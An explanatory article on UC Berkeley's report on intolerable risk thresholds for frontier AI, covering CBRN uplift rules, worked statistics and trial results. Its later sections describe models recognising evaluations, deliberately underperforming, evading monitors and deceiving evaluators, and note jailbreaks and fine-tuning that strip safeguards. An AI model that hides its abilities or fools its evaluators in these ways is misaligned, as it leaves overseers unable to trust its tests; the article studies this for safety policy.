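# UC Berkeley's recommendations on intolerable risk thresholds for AI

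## What the report is and why it was written

An intolerable risk threshold is a limit, set in advance by an AI developer or a government, beyond which the danger from an AI model is too great to accept. If a model crosses it, the developer must respond by adding safeguards, delaying release or, in the extreme, halting development. In February 2025, five researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), Deepika Raman, Nada Madkour, Evan R. Murphy, Krystal Jackson and Jessica Newman, published *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. The paper recommends how to set these thresholds for frontier models, which are highly capable general-purpose models at the leading edge of development. It was written for the companies that build these models and the governments that might regulate them. Both groups had promised progress on thresholds by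 that month, but there was no agreed method for setting them.

### The promises at Seoul

The promises date from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, held six months after the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. At Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable", to check how close its models were to those thresholds, to explain how it had chosen them, and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. If no mitigation could keep a risk below its threshold, the companies would, in the UK government's words, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They had until the next summit, in Paris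 in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. By then the UK government had added more organisations to the list.

The ministers who signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* planned to work with companies and researchers on identifying the level at which risk would be "severe", "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. A government could still tolerate a risk it calls severe. The statement therefore promises less than many accounts suggest. Raman and colleagues write that 27 nations and the EU announced their intent to define thresholds before Paris, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningful help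 to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and the evasion of human oversight. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

Neither text explains how to set a threshold. Under the companies' commitments, a threshold may be based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which the model is used, or any other relevant factor. The only formal requirement is that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, only three signatories had already released detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies could not get an answer from outside experts either. Researchers working with the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, surveyed 166 experts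 and ran a public consultation between August and October 2024, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold limits the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts by presumption as posing systemic risk. A company can work out its figure before training begins. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second will reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days. (Raman and colleagues give the unit as operations per second, which measures the speed of the hardware; the legal limit counts the total for the whole training run.)

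Compute is a poor measure of danger. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents frontier developers, defends the measure because more compute has so far gone together with more capability, but concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Better data, better model designs and more efficient training can all raise capability without more compute. If a new technique halves the compute that a given ability requires, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations will match an older one that needed 1.2 × 10²⁵, and will fall below the European limit. Choosing a limit is also difficult. Raman and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that a limit of 10²⁶ was above the compute used for most existing models and would catch only those with abilities that are hard to predict, that models at 10²⁵ might already be dangerous, and that a limit of 10²⁴ would burden many developers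 for little gain. They would use compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold limits what a model can do. Anthropic set one in 2024 at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Testers can check a model for this ability directly, without guessing how many people will try to build such a weapon. This is why all three early company policies use capability thresholds, and require tighter security for the model's parameters and other safeguards as a model approaches them.

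But capability is only part of risk. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model that teaches novices about CBRN weapons in a world where novices have almost no chance of getting the materials. The risk from that model might be tolerable. The word "significantly" also involves a judgement. Whoever decides that this much help is too much, and slightly less is acceptable, has judged how much risk the public should bear, usually without saying so.

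A risk threshold states explicitly how much risk is tolerable, as a likelihood and a severity of harm. Suppose a government rules that no model may raise the annual chance of an attack that kills over a thousand people by more than 1 in 10,000. People outside the field can understand and debate such a rule, and compare it with the limits that societies set for dams or reactors. But it is hard to find out whether a model complies, because there is no track record of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks from which to calculate a rate. If expert estimates of the risk a model adds range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, they fall on both sides of the limit, so the government can't tell whether the model complies.

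Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make the main case for starting from risk anyway, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They regard risk thresholds as more principled because the aim is to prevent harm, and capability matters only as a route to it. A developer can then work backwards from the risk limit to a capability limit. Suppose, under the 1-in-10,000 rule again, that 100 groups would attempt an attack in a given year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The existing risk is then about 1 in 10,000 a year. A model that doubles each group's chance adds another 1 in 10,000 a year, the most the rule allows, so the capability threshold belongs at a doubling. With 1,000 groups, the existing risk is ten times higher, and a model may raise each group's chance by only 10%.

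That example shows that the method makes its reasoning explicit, so a critic can see exactly which assumption to attack, but also that the answer shifts tenfold with a number nobody knows. Koessler and colleagues accept this limitation. They advise companies to define risk thresholds and use them to set capability thresholds, but for now to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. Raman and colleagues summarise them as arguing for thresholds "primarily in terms of 'risk'", which leaves out the advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds and makes the two papers look further apart than they are.

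Koessler and colleagues also argue that a risk limit should be stricter when it covers only some of the routes to disaster, and the Berkeley report adopts this point. A developer who has analysed two of ten routes needs a lower limit for those two, because the other eight also use up some of the risk society will tolerate. The limit must also be lower for a shorter period, so 1 in 1,000 per decade corresponds to roughly 1 in 10,000 per year.

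Raman and colleagues recommend using several measures together wherever a single one is hard to quantify. The case for this is fairly strong, because the measures have different weaknesses. Compute is easy to measure early, capability tests show what a particular model can do, and a risk estimate accounts for the number of users, their motives and the damage they could cause. The EU's criteria for systemic risk already combine measures, including a model's size, its training data and its reach, for example whether at least 10,000 business users have access to it. It is harder to decide what to do when a model passes on one measure and fails on another. Raman and colleagues' general advice to err on the side of safety suggests that the stricter result should apply, though they do not state this as a rule.

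### From misuse to societal harm

The paper went through two versions in three months. CLTC held a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November 2024 and released a first working paper that month, with Anthony Barrett as first author, to invite comment. A virtual workshop followed on 16 December. Participants in the two events came from universities, companies, civil society and government, and included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They did not necessarily endorse the paper. The November version covered malicious use, grouped by the capabilities a malicious user might exploit. The February version added harms that can occur without malicious use, advice that goes beyond capability testing, and case studies on CBRN weapons, models that mislead their testers, and misinformation.

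Raman and colleagues widened the scope because they had come to think that company frameworks focused too narrowly on single catastrophes, such as a biological attack. They consider cumulative harm from AI systems in critical domains more probable, such as automation with nothing done to soften its effects, or discrimination repeated across many thousands of decisions until existing inequalities become entrenched. Workshop participants pressed this point, and Raman and colleagues saw the same concern in the second draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published three days after the workshop. The code sets out detailed commitments for developers under the AI Act. They also worried that a short list of exotic dangers lets companies escape responsibility for ordinary ones. Their evidence that slow harms are more likely consists of these consultations and policy drafts, and they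 do not estimate the probabilities.

The resulting definition of intolerable risks broadly covers severe harm to public safety or human rights, severe inequality or economic loss, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may come from deliberate misuse, from system failures, from a chain of events that nobody intended, or from failures that cascade or coincide. The report holds that no benefit can justify accepting such risks, and it weighs risks against benefits only below the intolerable level.

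They then select eight categories:

- CBRN weapons
- cyber attacks
- model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

Environmental damage is outside the scope. Raman and colleagues write that these categories feature in most policies from developers and governments, but in their own comparison of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, only weapons, cyber operations and autonomy appear in all three. OpenAI's framework also covers persuasion, which includes tests for deception. Raman and colleagues were asking companies to accept something new with the last three categories on the list.

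The report covers such a broad range of risks that it is harder to meet the Seoul requirement that someone be able to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testers can question a model about pathogens before its release, but they cannot observe in it the joint effect of thousands of hiring and lending systems over ten years. The phrase "unwelcome alteration of values" also leaves unclear who must find the change unwelcome. The report therefore varies the consequences of crossing a threshold. Where good tests exist, as they might for CBRN weapons, crossing it could stop development or release. For misinformation and other compounding harms, it might instead rule out certain uses or require the developer to add safeguards before continuing.

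### "Good, not perfect"

Raman and colleagues call for "good, not perfect" thresholds. Evidence on these harms is scarce, and for the worst of them society cannot wait for more, because it would come only from the harm happening. So they prefer an early, rough limit with a margin of safety to an exact one that comes too late.

The Berkeley researchers set out to reconcile the many competing classifications of AI harm, but gave up on a universal taxonomy after concluding that the differences between them are informative. For example, when a model produces false information, its developer sees an obstacle to sales. A company building on the model may see the problem as undisclosed training data, a user may simply trust the output too much, and a newspaper may fear for public trust in information. A single taxonomy would have to pick one of these descriptions. The report also offers no standard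 scale of severity, no definitive likelihoods, and no explicit red lines for intolerable outcomes.

This restraint is slightly at odds with the executive summary, which refers to "clear threshold recommendations". The report proposes thresholds in all eight categories, but it states them in words such as "substantially", and where it illustrates a numerical version it uses x% and y% for others to fill in. A company working to the Paris deadline would have found a procedure and a starting position in the report, but would still have had to choose the most contentious numbers.

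### The policy setting in February 2025

US policy was changing while Raman and colleagues were finishing the paper. On 24 October 2024 President Biden had issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It gave the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 180 days to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models and to issue guidance on measuring whether models could help to develop biological and chemical weapons or automate cyber attacks. According to Raman and colleagues, the memorandum also called on federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" in AI applications. NIST had already published guidance on managing the misuse of frontier models, and another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration,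 wanted the government to maintain a set of risk cases and thresholds for models whose parameters anyone can download.

Much of this activity grew out of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023 and which used a compute threshold to identify high-risk models. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The memorandum, which carried out one of the order's directives, set 180-day deadlines that were not due until late April. Raman and colleagues had drafted most of their paper before the rescission, which they acknowledge in a footnote, so much of the American policy they describe stemmed from an order that was no longer in force.

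In Europe, by contrast, developers would have to state the conditions in which they would not proceed with a model because they could not keep its risk below an unacceptable level, under the second draft of the Code of Practice. This was close to what the companies had promised voluntarily at Seoul, but it was now attached to a law. The European Commission planned to publish the final version in May 2025.

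## How to set a threshold with a margin of safety

Raman and colleagues propose specific numbers for CBRN weapons. In their five-step method, a developer picks a scenario, chooses a baseline, measures how much the model helps, sets the threshold, and allows for error in the measurement.

### Scenario and baseline

A scenario specifies who is attempting an attack, how skilled they are and which stage of the work they have reached. Skill matters because a model that explains textbook biology clearly could greatly help a science undergraduate without helping a professional virologist. Nobody can list every scenario, so Raman and colleagues advise starting with a few and covering enough materials, attackers and skill levels to sample the main possibilities. They also want developers to consider combinations, because a model with detailed knowledge but poor planning becomes more dangerous if a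 user can pair it with another that plans well.

The baseline is what the same people could achieve without the model. For novices, this usually means what they could achieve with the internet, which Anthropic uses in its trials because it is the most easily accessible alternative to an AI model. For skilled attackers, Raman and colleagues would add specialist textbooks and technical documents that are not on the open web.

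If a developer compares each new model only with the last one released, small increases in risk can add up to more than the limit allows. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope. A developer might still prefer this comparison because people can already use the old model. Suppose novices with only the internet score 30 out of 100 on a planning task, and three successive models raise the score to 40, 50 and 60. Each model adds 10 points to the one before, which is within a limit of 25, but together they add 30. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers cannot withdraw them, so each release permanently raises the baseline for judging the next.

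A threshold for intolerable risk has to count all the risk AI has added, so a fixed baseline seems right. In 2026, Anthropic was still measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023. A reasonable objection is that holding back a new model prevents little harm if a comparable one is already free to download. Raman and colleagues accept that comparing models is useful for estimating marginal risk, the risk that one particular release adds, but they deny that existing risk justifies adding more.

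### Measuring the help

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. One group uses only the internet, while the other also uses the model, and specialists grade each group's work for accuracy, completeness or likelihood of success. Because these studies are slow and expensive, Raman and colleagues suggest first screening models with a cheap standard set of questions and saving intensive expert testing for models that score high. Testers should work with a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. They should also be able to give it tools or train it further, since an attacker might do the same.

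### From detectable to severe

The next step is to decide how much help is too much. Raman and colleagues distinguish three levels of added risk: detectable, substantial and severe. A detectable increase is one that a careful test can pick up, such as a 10% improvement in a single measure like accuracy. It should prompt more testing and early work on safeguards. The threshold should be higher, because setting it at this level would penalize companies for running sensitive tests, and a large enough trial can find a statistically significant effect too small to matter. A severe increase brings a non-expert up to the level of a human expert. The threshold belongs between these two levels, at a substantial increase, which they define only as "something greater than detectable".

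The margin of safety is the distance from substantial to severe. One reason for it is that developers can't recall an open-weight model that proves more dangerous than the tests suggested, whereas they can cut off access to a model that runs on their own servers. Other people can also train an open-weight model further to add abilities. Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold halfway to expert level, especially for open-weight models.

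Safeguards are also unreliable. Users can bypass them with prompts written to defeat them (jailbreaks) or remove them by further training the model on a small set of examples (fine-tuning). In a later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several leading models for difficult biology problems, and 89.6% of the novices gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

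Computing power gets cheaper. If its price halved every year, a fine-tuning run that costs $80,000 today would cost $10,000 in three years, and many more people could afford to adapt an open-weight model. A threshold without a margin could become too loose before anyone revised it.

Raman and colleagues hold that some thresholds should ignore safeguards altogether, at least while safeguards remain so easy to defeat, but they do not specify which thresholds. This position is in tension with the words "unless adequately mitigated" in the Seoul commitments, which let a company release a very capable model if its safeguards are good enough. The argument for ignoring safeguards is strong for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. It is weaker for a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and close an account. One way to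 reconcile the two positions is to measure capability with the safeguards off and consider safeguards only when deciding how to respond.

### The rules in numbers

Under the proposed rules, a model presents an intolerable CBRN risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does any of the following that applies to the way testers rate it:

- It raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25%, in absolute terms.
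- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25%, in absolute terms.
- For results rated in other terms, by comparison with human experts, it takes non-experts at least halfway from their baseline to expert level, if that is an absolute gain of at least 10%.

An absolute increase of 25% means 25 percentage points, so a rise from 30% to 55% would qualify. The 10% minimum in the halfway rule is meant to exclude trivial effects, although Raman and colleagues also give 10% as an example of a merely detectable effect.

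The Berkeley paper compares these rules with two earlier lines from Anthropic. The yellow line was an absolute increase of 25% in accuracy, and the red line was a non-expert reaching expert level. The paper sets its threshold at about the yellow line and treats the red line as severe. Anthropic had described its red line as a "substantial lowering of barriers", so it used "substantial" for a much higher level of danger than the paper does.

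The rules can give different thresholds. When the gap between novices and experts is less than 50 points, the halfway rule is usually stricter, because half the gap is less than 25 points. If the gap is less than 25 points, novices will reach expert level before gaining 25 points, so the 25-point rule leaves no margin of safety.

### Allowing for error

Suppose the threshold is a gain of 25 points in the quality of novices' plans, scored out of 100. Novices with only the internet score 30, and novices with a model score 50. The mean gain is 20 points, but the trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 11 to 29. Raman and colleagues offer two tests. A developer can check whether the mean gain is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the interval is. The model passes the first test because 20 is below 25, but fails the second because 29 is not.

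When an interval overlaps the threshold, the paper recommends a larger study. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many participants, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. If the mean stayed at 20, the new interval would run from 15.5 to 24.5, and the model would pass both tests.

Raman and colleagues do not choose between the tests, but the upper bound fits their approach better. It puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, because a model cannot pass on the basis of a small, noisy trial. If only the mean counts, a model can pass as easily with a trial of eight people as with one of eight hundred.

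Suppose that experts score 70 on the same task. The model raised novices' scores from 30 to 50, which is halfway to the expert score and a gain of more than 10 points. Under the halfway rule, the model has crossed the threshold, with no change in what anyone did. If experts score 90, halfway is 60 and the model has not crossed it. A company that can choose how to express its results can therefore choose whether its model crosses the threshold, unless someone sets the measure before the trial begins.

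### What a yearly limit would add

A model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 11% makes the attacker eleven times as likely to succeed, but it does not trigger any threshold. The rule for probabilities requires an increase of 25 percentage points, and this increase is 10.

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan look to nuclear energy and aviation for lessons in managing AI risk. A risk threshold, such as a nuclear safety goal that limits the probability of harm per year, would register a rise in an attack's chance of success from 1% to 11%, because it also accounts for the number of attempts and deaths. With five attempts a year, that rise increases the expected number of successful attacks from 0.05 to 0.55 a year, and the chance of at least one from about 5% to 44%. If each successful attack killed 1,000 people, expected deaths would go from 50 to 550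 a year. By contrast, a model that raises the chance of success from 40% to 65% for a type of attack attempted once a century crosses the 25-point threshold, but adds only one successful attack every 400 years on average.

The numbers needed to set any risk threshold are hard to find, which is why Raman and colleagues use uplift studies for CBRN weapons. They cite an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidental laboratory releases could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The upper figure is more than twenty times the lower, and critics disputed the assumptions behind the estimate.

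Raman and colleagues do draw on probabilistic risk assessment, which industries such as nuclear power use to estimate how likely different accidents are and how much harm each would do. Anna Katariina Wisakanto, Avyay Casheekar and Richard Mallah adapted the method to AI in 2025. An assessor using their framework examines a model's capabilities, its areas of knowledge and the parts of society it could affect, then places each danger, including harms that escalate or set off others, on a grid of likelihood and severity. Raman and colleagues adopt the grid, the standard scales for comparing unlike harms, and the practice of splitting a broad ability into parts such as knowledge, planning and execution.

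The UC Berkeley researchers would not rely on this method alone, because assessors might then consider only the dangers to which they can assign a meaningful probability. They also think the method leaves its own uncertainties too unclear and takes each hazard as given, even though it may be possible to remove it. They would combine the method with others that aim to remove hazards.

### The rules against real trials

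Uplift studies are still uncommon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI companies and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic, though OpenAI and Meta had run such studies on earlier models.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported its trial in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use a model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

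Two independent trials appeared in February 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and randomly chose who could use AI. The tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices written and coding problems in biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Both teams had to keep AI summaries out of search results to create an internet-only group.

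| Trial and measure | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Against the 25-point rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Opus 4, plan score | 25% | 63% | 38 | Crosses |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4, plan score | 25% | 42% | 17 | Mean below, upper bound above |
| Hong and colleagues, core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | Below on both tests |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture only | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 | Mean below, upper bound above |
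| Zhang and colleagues, virology test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | Mean below |
| Zhang and colleagues, human pathogen test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | Crosses |

Opus 4 crosses the threshold easily, but Sonnet 4 is a harder case. Anthropic gives margins of error of 13 points for the control group and 11 for Sonnet 4. The upper bound on Sonnet 4's gain is above 25 points whether these margins are standard deviations or 95% intervals.

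Anthropic judged the same results by ratio. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and 5 times a significant additional risk, and it measured 2.53 times for Opus 4. Since the control group scored 25%, an uplift of 2.8 times would have required a score of 70%, a gain of 45 points, and 5 times would have required an impossible 125%. The ratio rule was therefore much more permissive than the Berkeley rule in this trial, though it would be stricter if the control group scored near zero. Anthropic still considered the result too close to the limit and released Opus 4 with stronger protections. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, which an average score can hide.

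The laboratory trial is more reassuring. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gain of 21.6 points, and the counts imply a 95% upper bound on the gain of only about 7 points. But so few people succeeded that the trial cannot rule out a doubling of the success rate. From a baseline of 6.6%, AI would have had to make novices nearly five times as successful to trigger the 25-point rule. The pooled estimate across all the tasks is that AI multiplied success by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

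The rules apply to each relevant stage of an attack, so the result for cell culture (growing cells in a dish) counts separately. The gain there was 13.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 28. As in the invented example above, the mean is under the threshold and the upper bound is over it, even with more than 70 people in each group.

Zhang and colleagues found larger effects on their written tests. Their headline result was an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The gain in percentage points was more modest, with average accuracy rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The two Berkeley rules classify the virology result very differently. Novices with AI gained 22.6 points, just short of the 25 needed for "substantial" under one rule. But they scored 27.7%, while experts without AI scored 22.2%, so the result is already "severe" under the rule that compares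 them with experts. The rules fit these tests only loosely, because answering exam questions is not the same as planning an attack.

The laboratory trial is better evidence of what novices can physically do. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst case. Models have improved a great deal since. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, working alone, scored 56% on the virology test. A novice who copied its answers would score about 51 points higher than the internet-only group in Zhang and colleagues' trial.

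Anthropic's more recent human trials are harder to compare with the rules. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. In the text, Anthropic gives no average for the six people with only the internet and reports only that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better. If plan quality is measured as the share of failures avoided, the 25% threshold equals a difference of 4.5 failures, so the model would cross it if the internet-only group averaged at least 8.8. Anthropic's own test was whether the group using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 failures,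 which measures the quality of the protocols, not how much the model improved them.

For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a trial with five teams of three and reported the uplift in words, as moderate to high at most stages. No team produced a plan free of critical gaps. In a separate exercise on defending crops against a hypothetical engineered disease, two of three teams led by general biologists outperformed all three teams led by specialists. Every team had Mythos 5, so the exercise has no baseline for measuring uplift, but the result looks like non-experts reaching expert level, the point at which Raman and colleagues would call the risk severe.

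## Thresholds for deception, misinformation and cyberattacks

Most of the thresholds that Raman and colleagues propose are much less precise than their rules for CBRN weapons. The table paraphrases all eight and shows whether a tester could apply each one as written.

| Category | A model presents an intolerable risk if | Can a tester check this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | it is substantially more useful than existing sources for learning about, planning or carrying out an attack | Yes, with the numerical rules |
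| Cyber attacks | it can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes new targets | Partly |
| Model autonomy | it does open-ended work critical to improving AI models, can copy itself or escape, can help develop lethal autonomous weapons, or substantially speeds up sensitive research | Partly |
| Persuasion and manipulation | it gives fraudsters better methods than they already have, or produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm | Partly |
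| Deception | it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety | Not directly |
| Toxicity | it complies with requests for illegal toxic content, or its output helps cause large-scale violence or human rights violations | First part only, before release |
| Discrimination | it fails industry fairness standards and produces substantially unequal outcomes | Yes, once someone chooses the standard |
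| Socioeconomic disruption | it can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate mitigation, leaving large groups with no means to live | No |

The toxicity rule is easy to test but very strict. Read literally, it puts any model with a known jailbreak for illegal material over the threshold, because one successful request is enough. For discrimination, Raman and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that the ratio between two groups' outcomes should fall between 0.8 and 1.2. A lending system that approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another has a ratio of 0.75 and fails.

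Testing a model cannot by itself show whether it is "outpacing cyberdefense development", because that also depends on how fast companies repair their software. The jobs threshold does not quantify "substantial", and it also depends on government policy. A model that displaces a million workers might be tolerable in a country with a basic income but not in one without. Developers would probably learn that a model had crossed this threshold only after the jobs were lost.

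### Deception and the 60% proxy

A model that can hide its abilities could pass the tests for every other risk category. Raman and colleagues imagine one that deliberately does badly on CBRN tests, is released to the public and then helps a terrorist make a pathogen. They are highly confident that developers should not let a model become capable of such substantial and persistent deception, but much less sure how to detect it.

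Researchers can test a model for deception by checking whether its answers are consistent, or by giving it a supposedly private scratchpad and reading what it writes there. But a more capable model might detect that someone reads the scratchpad. Other researchers are developing a kind of lie detector that compares a model's internal representation of whether a statement is true with what the model writes. Raman and colleagues consider none of these methods mature enough for high-stakes decisions.

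They therefore suggest testing whether a model can recognise when it is being evaluated, since a deceptive model would need this ability to behave differently in tests. The ability is one part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Under the proposed rule, "barring strong evidence of alignment", a model presents an intolerable risk if it can tell evaluation from real use with at least 60% probability. They have less confidence in this proxy, and advise regulators to rely mainly on the broader threshold.

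A limit of 60% leaves a wide margin of safety. If a model hides a dangerous ability whenever it detects a test, recognises 60% of tests, and makes its mistakes independently, it has only a 0.6% chance of hiding the ability in all of ten tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, that chance rises to 60%. A model at the limit could lower its average score but would be unlikely to hide an ability completely.

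The test should contain equal numbers of evaluations and real conversations. If nine in ten items were evaluations, a model could score 90% by always answering "evaluation". On a balanced test, developers need about 153 items to distinguish 60% accuracy from guessing, if they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the ability:

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 153

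A model that scores about 57% on 153 items is probably not guessing, but its true accuracy could still exceed the 60% limit. The model would have to score less than about 53.5% for the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval to fall below 60%.

A score of 40% is as informative as one of 60%, because anyone could reverse the model's answers and be right 60% of the time. Raman and colleagues note that a score well below 50% could indicate a bias or other problem in the model or the test. It could also mean that the model recognises tests and gives wrong answers on purpose. The rule should cover scores of 40% or less. A test for deviations in both directions would need about 194 items.

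Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a model could recognise every test and still score 50% throughout its training by answering at random. Their proxy works only if models answer as well as they can until they become able to deceive. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a high score is still a useful warning.

### Whether current models exceed the proxy

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues built a test of how well models can tell evaluations from real conversations, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best results among nine models were an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where models act as agents. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination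 gives 1.

Li and colleagues tested 12 more recent models on 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether someone would use the output or grade it, and averaged the answers. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

These figures can be compared with the 60% limit, although they are not accuracy rates. Let J be the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the share of evaluations a model flags and the share of real conversations it wrongly flags. AUROC cannot exceed ½ + J − J²/2. On a balanced test, 60% accuracy corresponds to J = 0.2, which caps AUROC at 0.68. Any model with a higher AUROC can therefore exceed 60% accuracy at a well-chosen cutoff. Even a model with an AUROC of 0.76 can reach at least 65%.

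All 12 models exceed the limit on this benchmark. But they were answering a direct question about a finished transcript, which is probably easier than noticing a test while working. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what models would recognise unprompted, as long as the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

The choice of test also matters. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used their own institute's coding sessions with Claude as the real conversations. They summarised the tasks, reran them in a simulated environment, and asked Claude models which of two transcripts came from an evaluation. Most models did worse than chance, and the best scored 62%. Choosing between two transcripts is easier than judging one. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width, 62% on pairs corresponds to about 59% on single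 transcripts, just under the limit.

The same models could recognise tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable, because ordinary use rarely involves such high-stakes tasks. A developer could therefore get a model under the limit by testing it on routine coding, even if it still recognised the tests that matter most. The proxy should apply to the tests a developer uses to judge safety.

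A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked at whether the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between tests and ordinary use. A simple statistical detector achieved an AUROC above 0.7 on every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that it suspected a test. Such a detector could help with the problem of random answers because it doesn't rely on the model's honesty. But Heidari and colleagues compared ordinary chats with benchmark questions, so their detector may partly have picked up differences in style. Anthropic has found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations also largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

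The evidence suggests that leading models passed the 60% limit in 2025. Raman and colleagues write that once a model reaches this limit, "scaling should cease" and developers should treat the model with serious caution. If developers had followed this rule, they would have had to stop scaling up their models that year unless they had strong evidence of alignment.

They probably lack such evidence even now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for an earlier model, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, but warns that evaluation awareness limits what the company's alignment tests can show. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an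 outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. Once a model recognises tests, good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of alignment, so the exception would have to rest on other evidence, such as monitoring of real use.

Models may be approaching the broader deception threshold too. GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing abilities useful for a longer-term goal, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being detected. OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that Astra would do it unprompted. But the Berkeley threshold concerns capability, and this result is close to what it describes.

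### Misinformation

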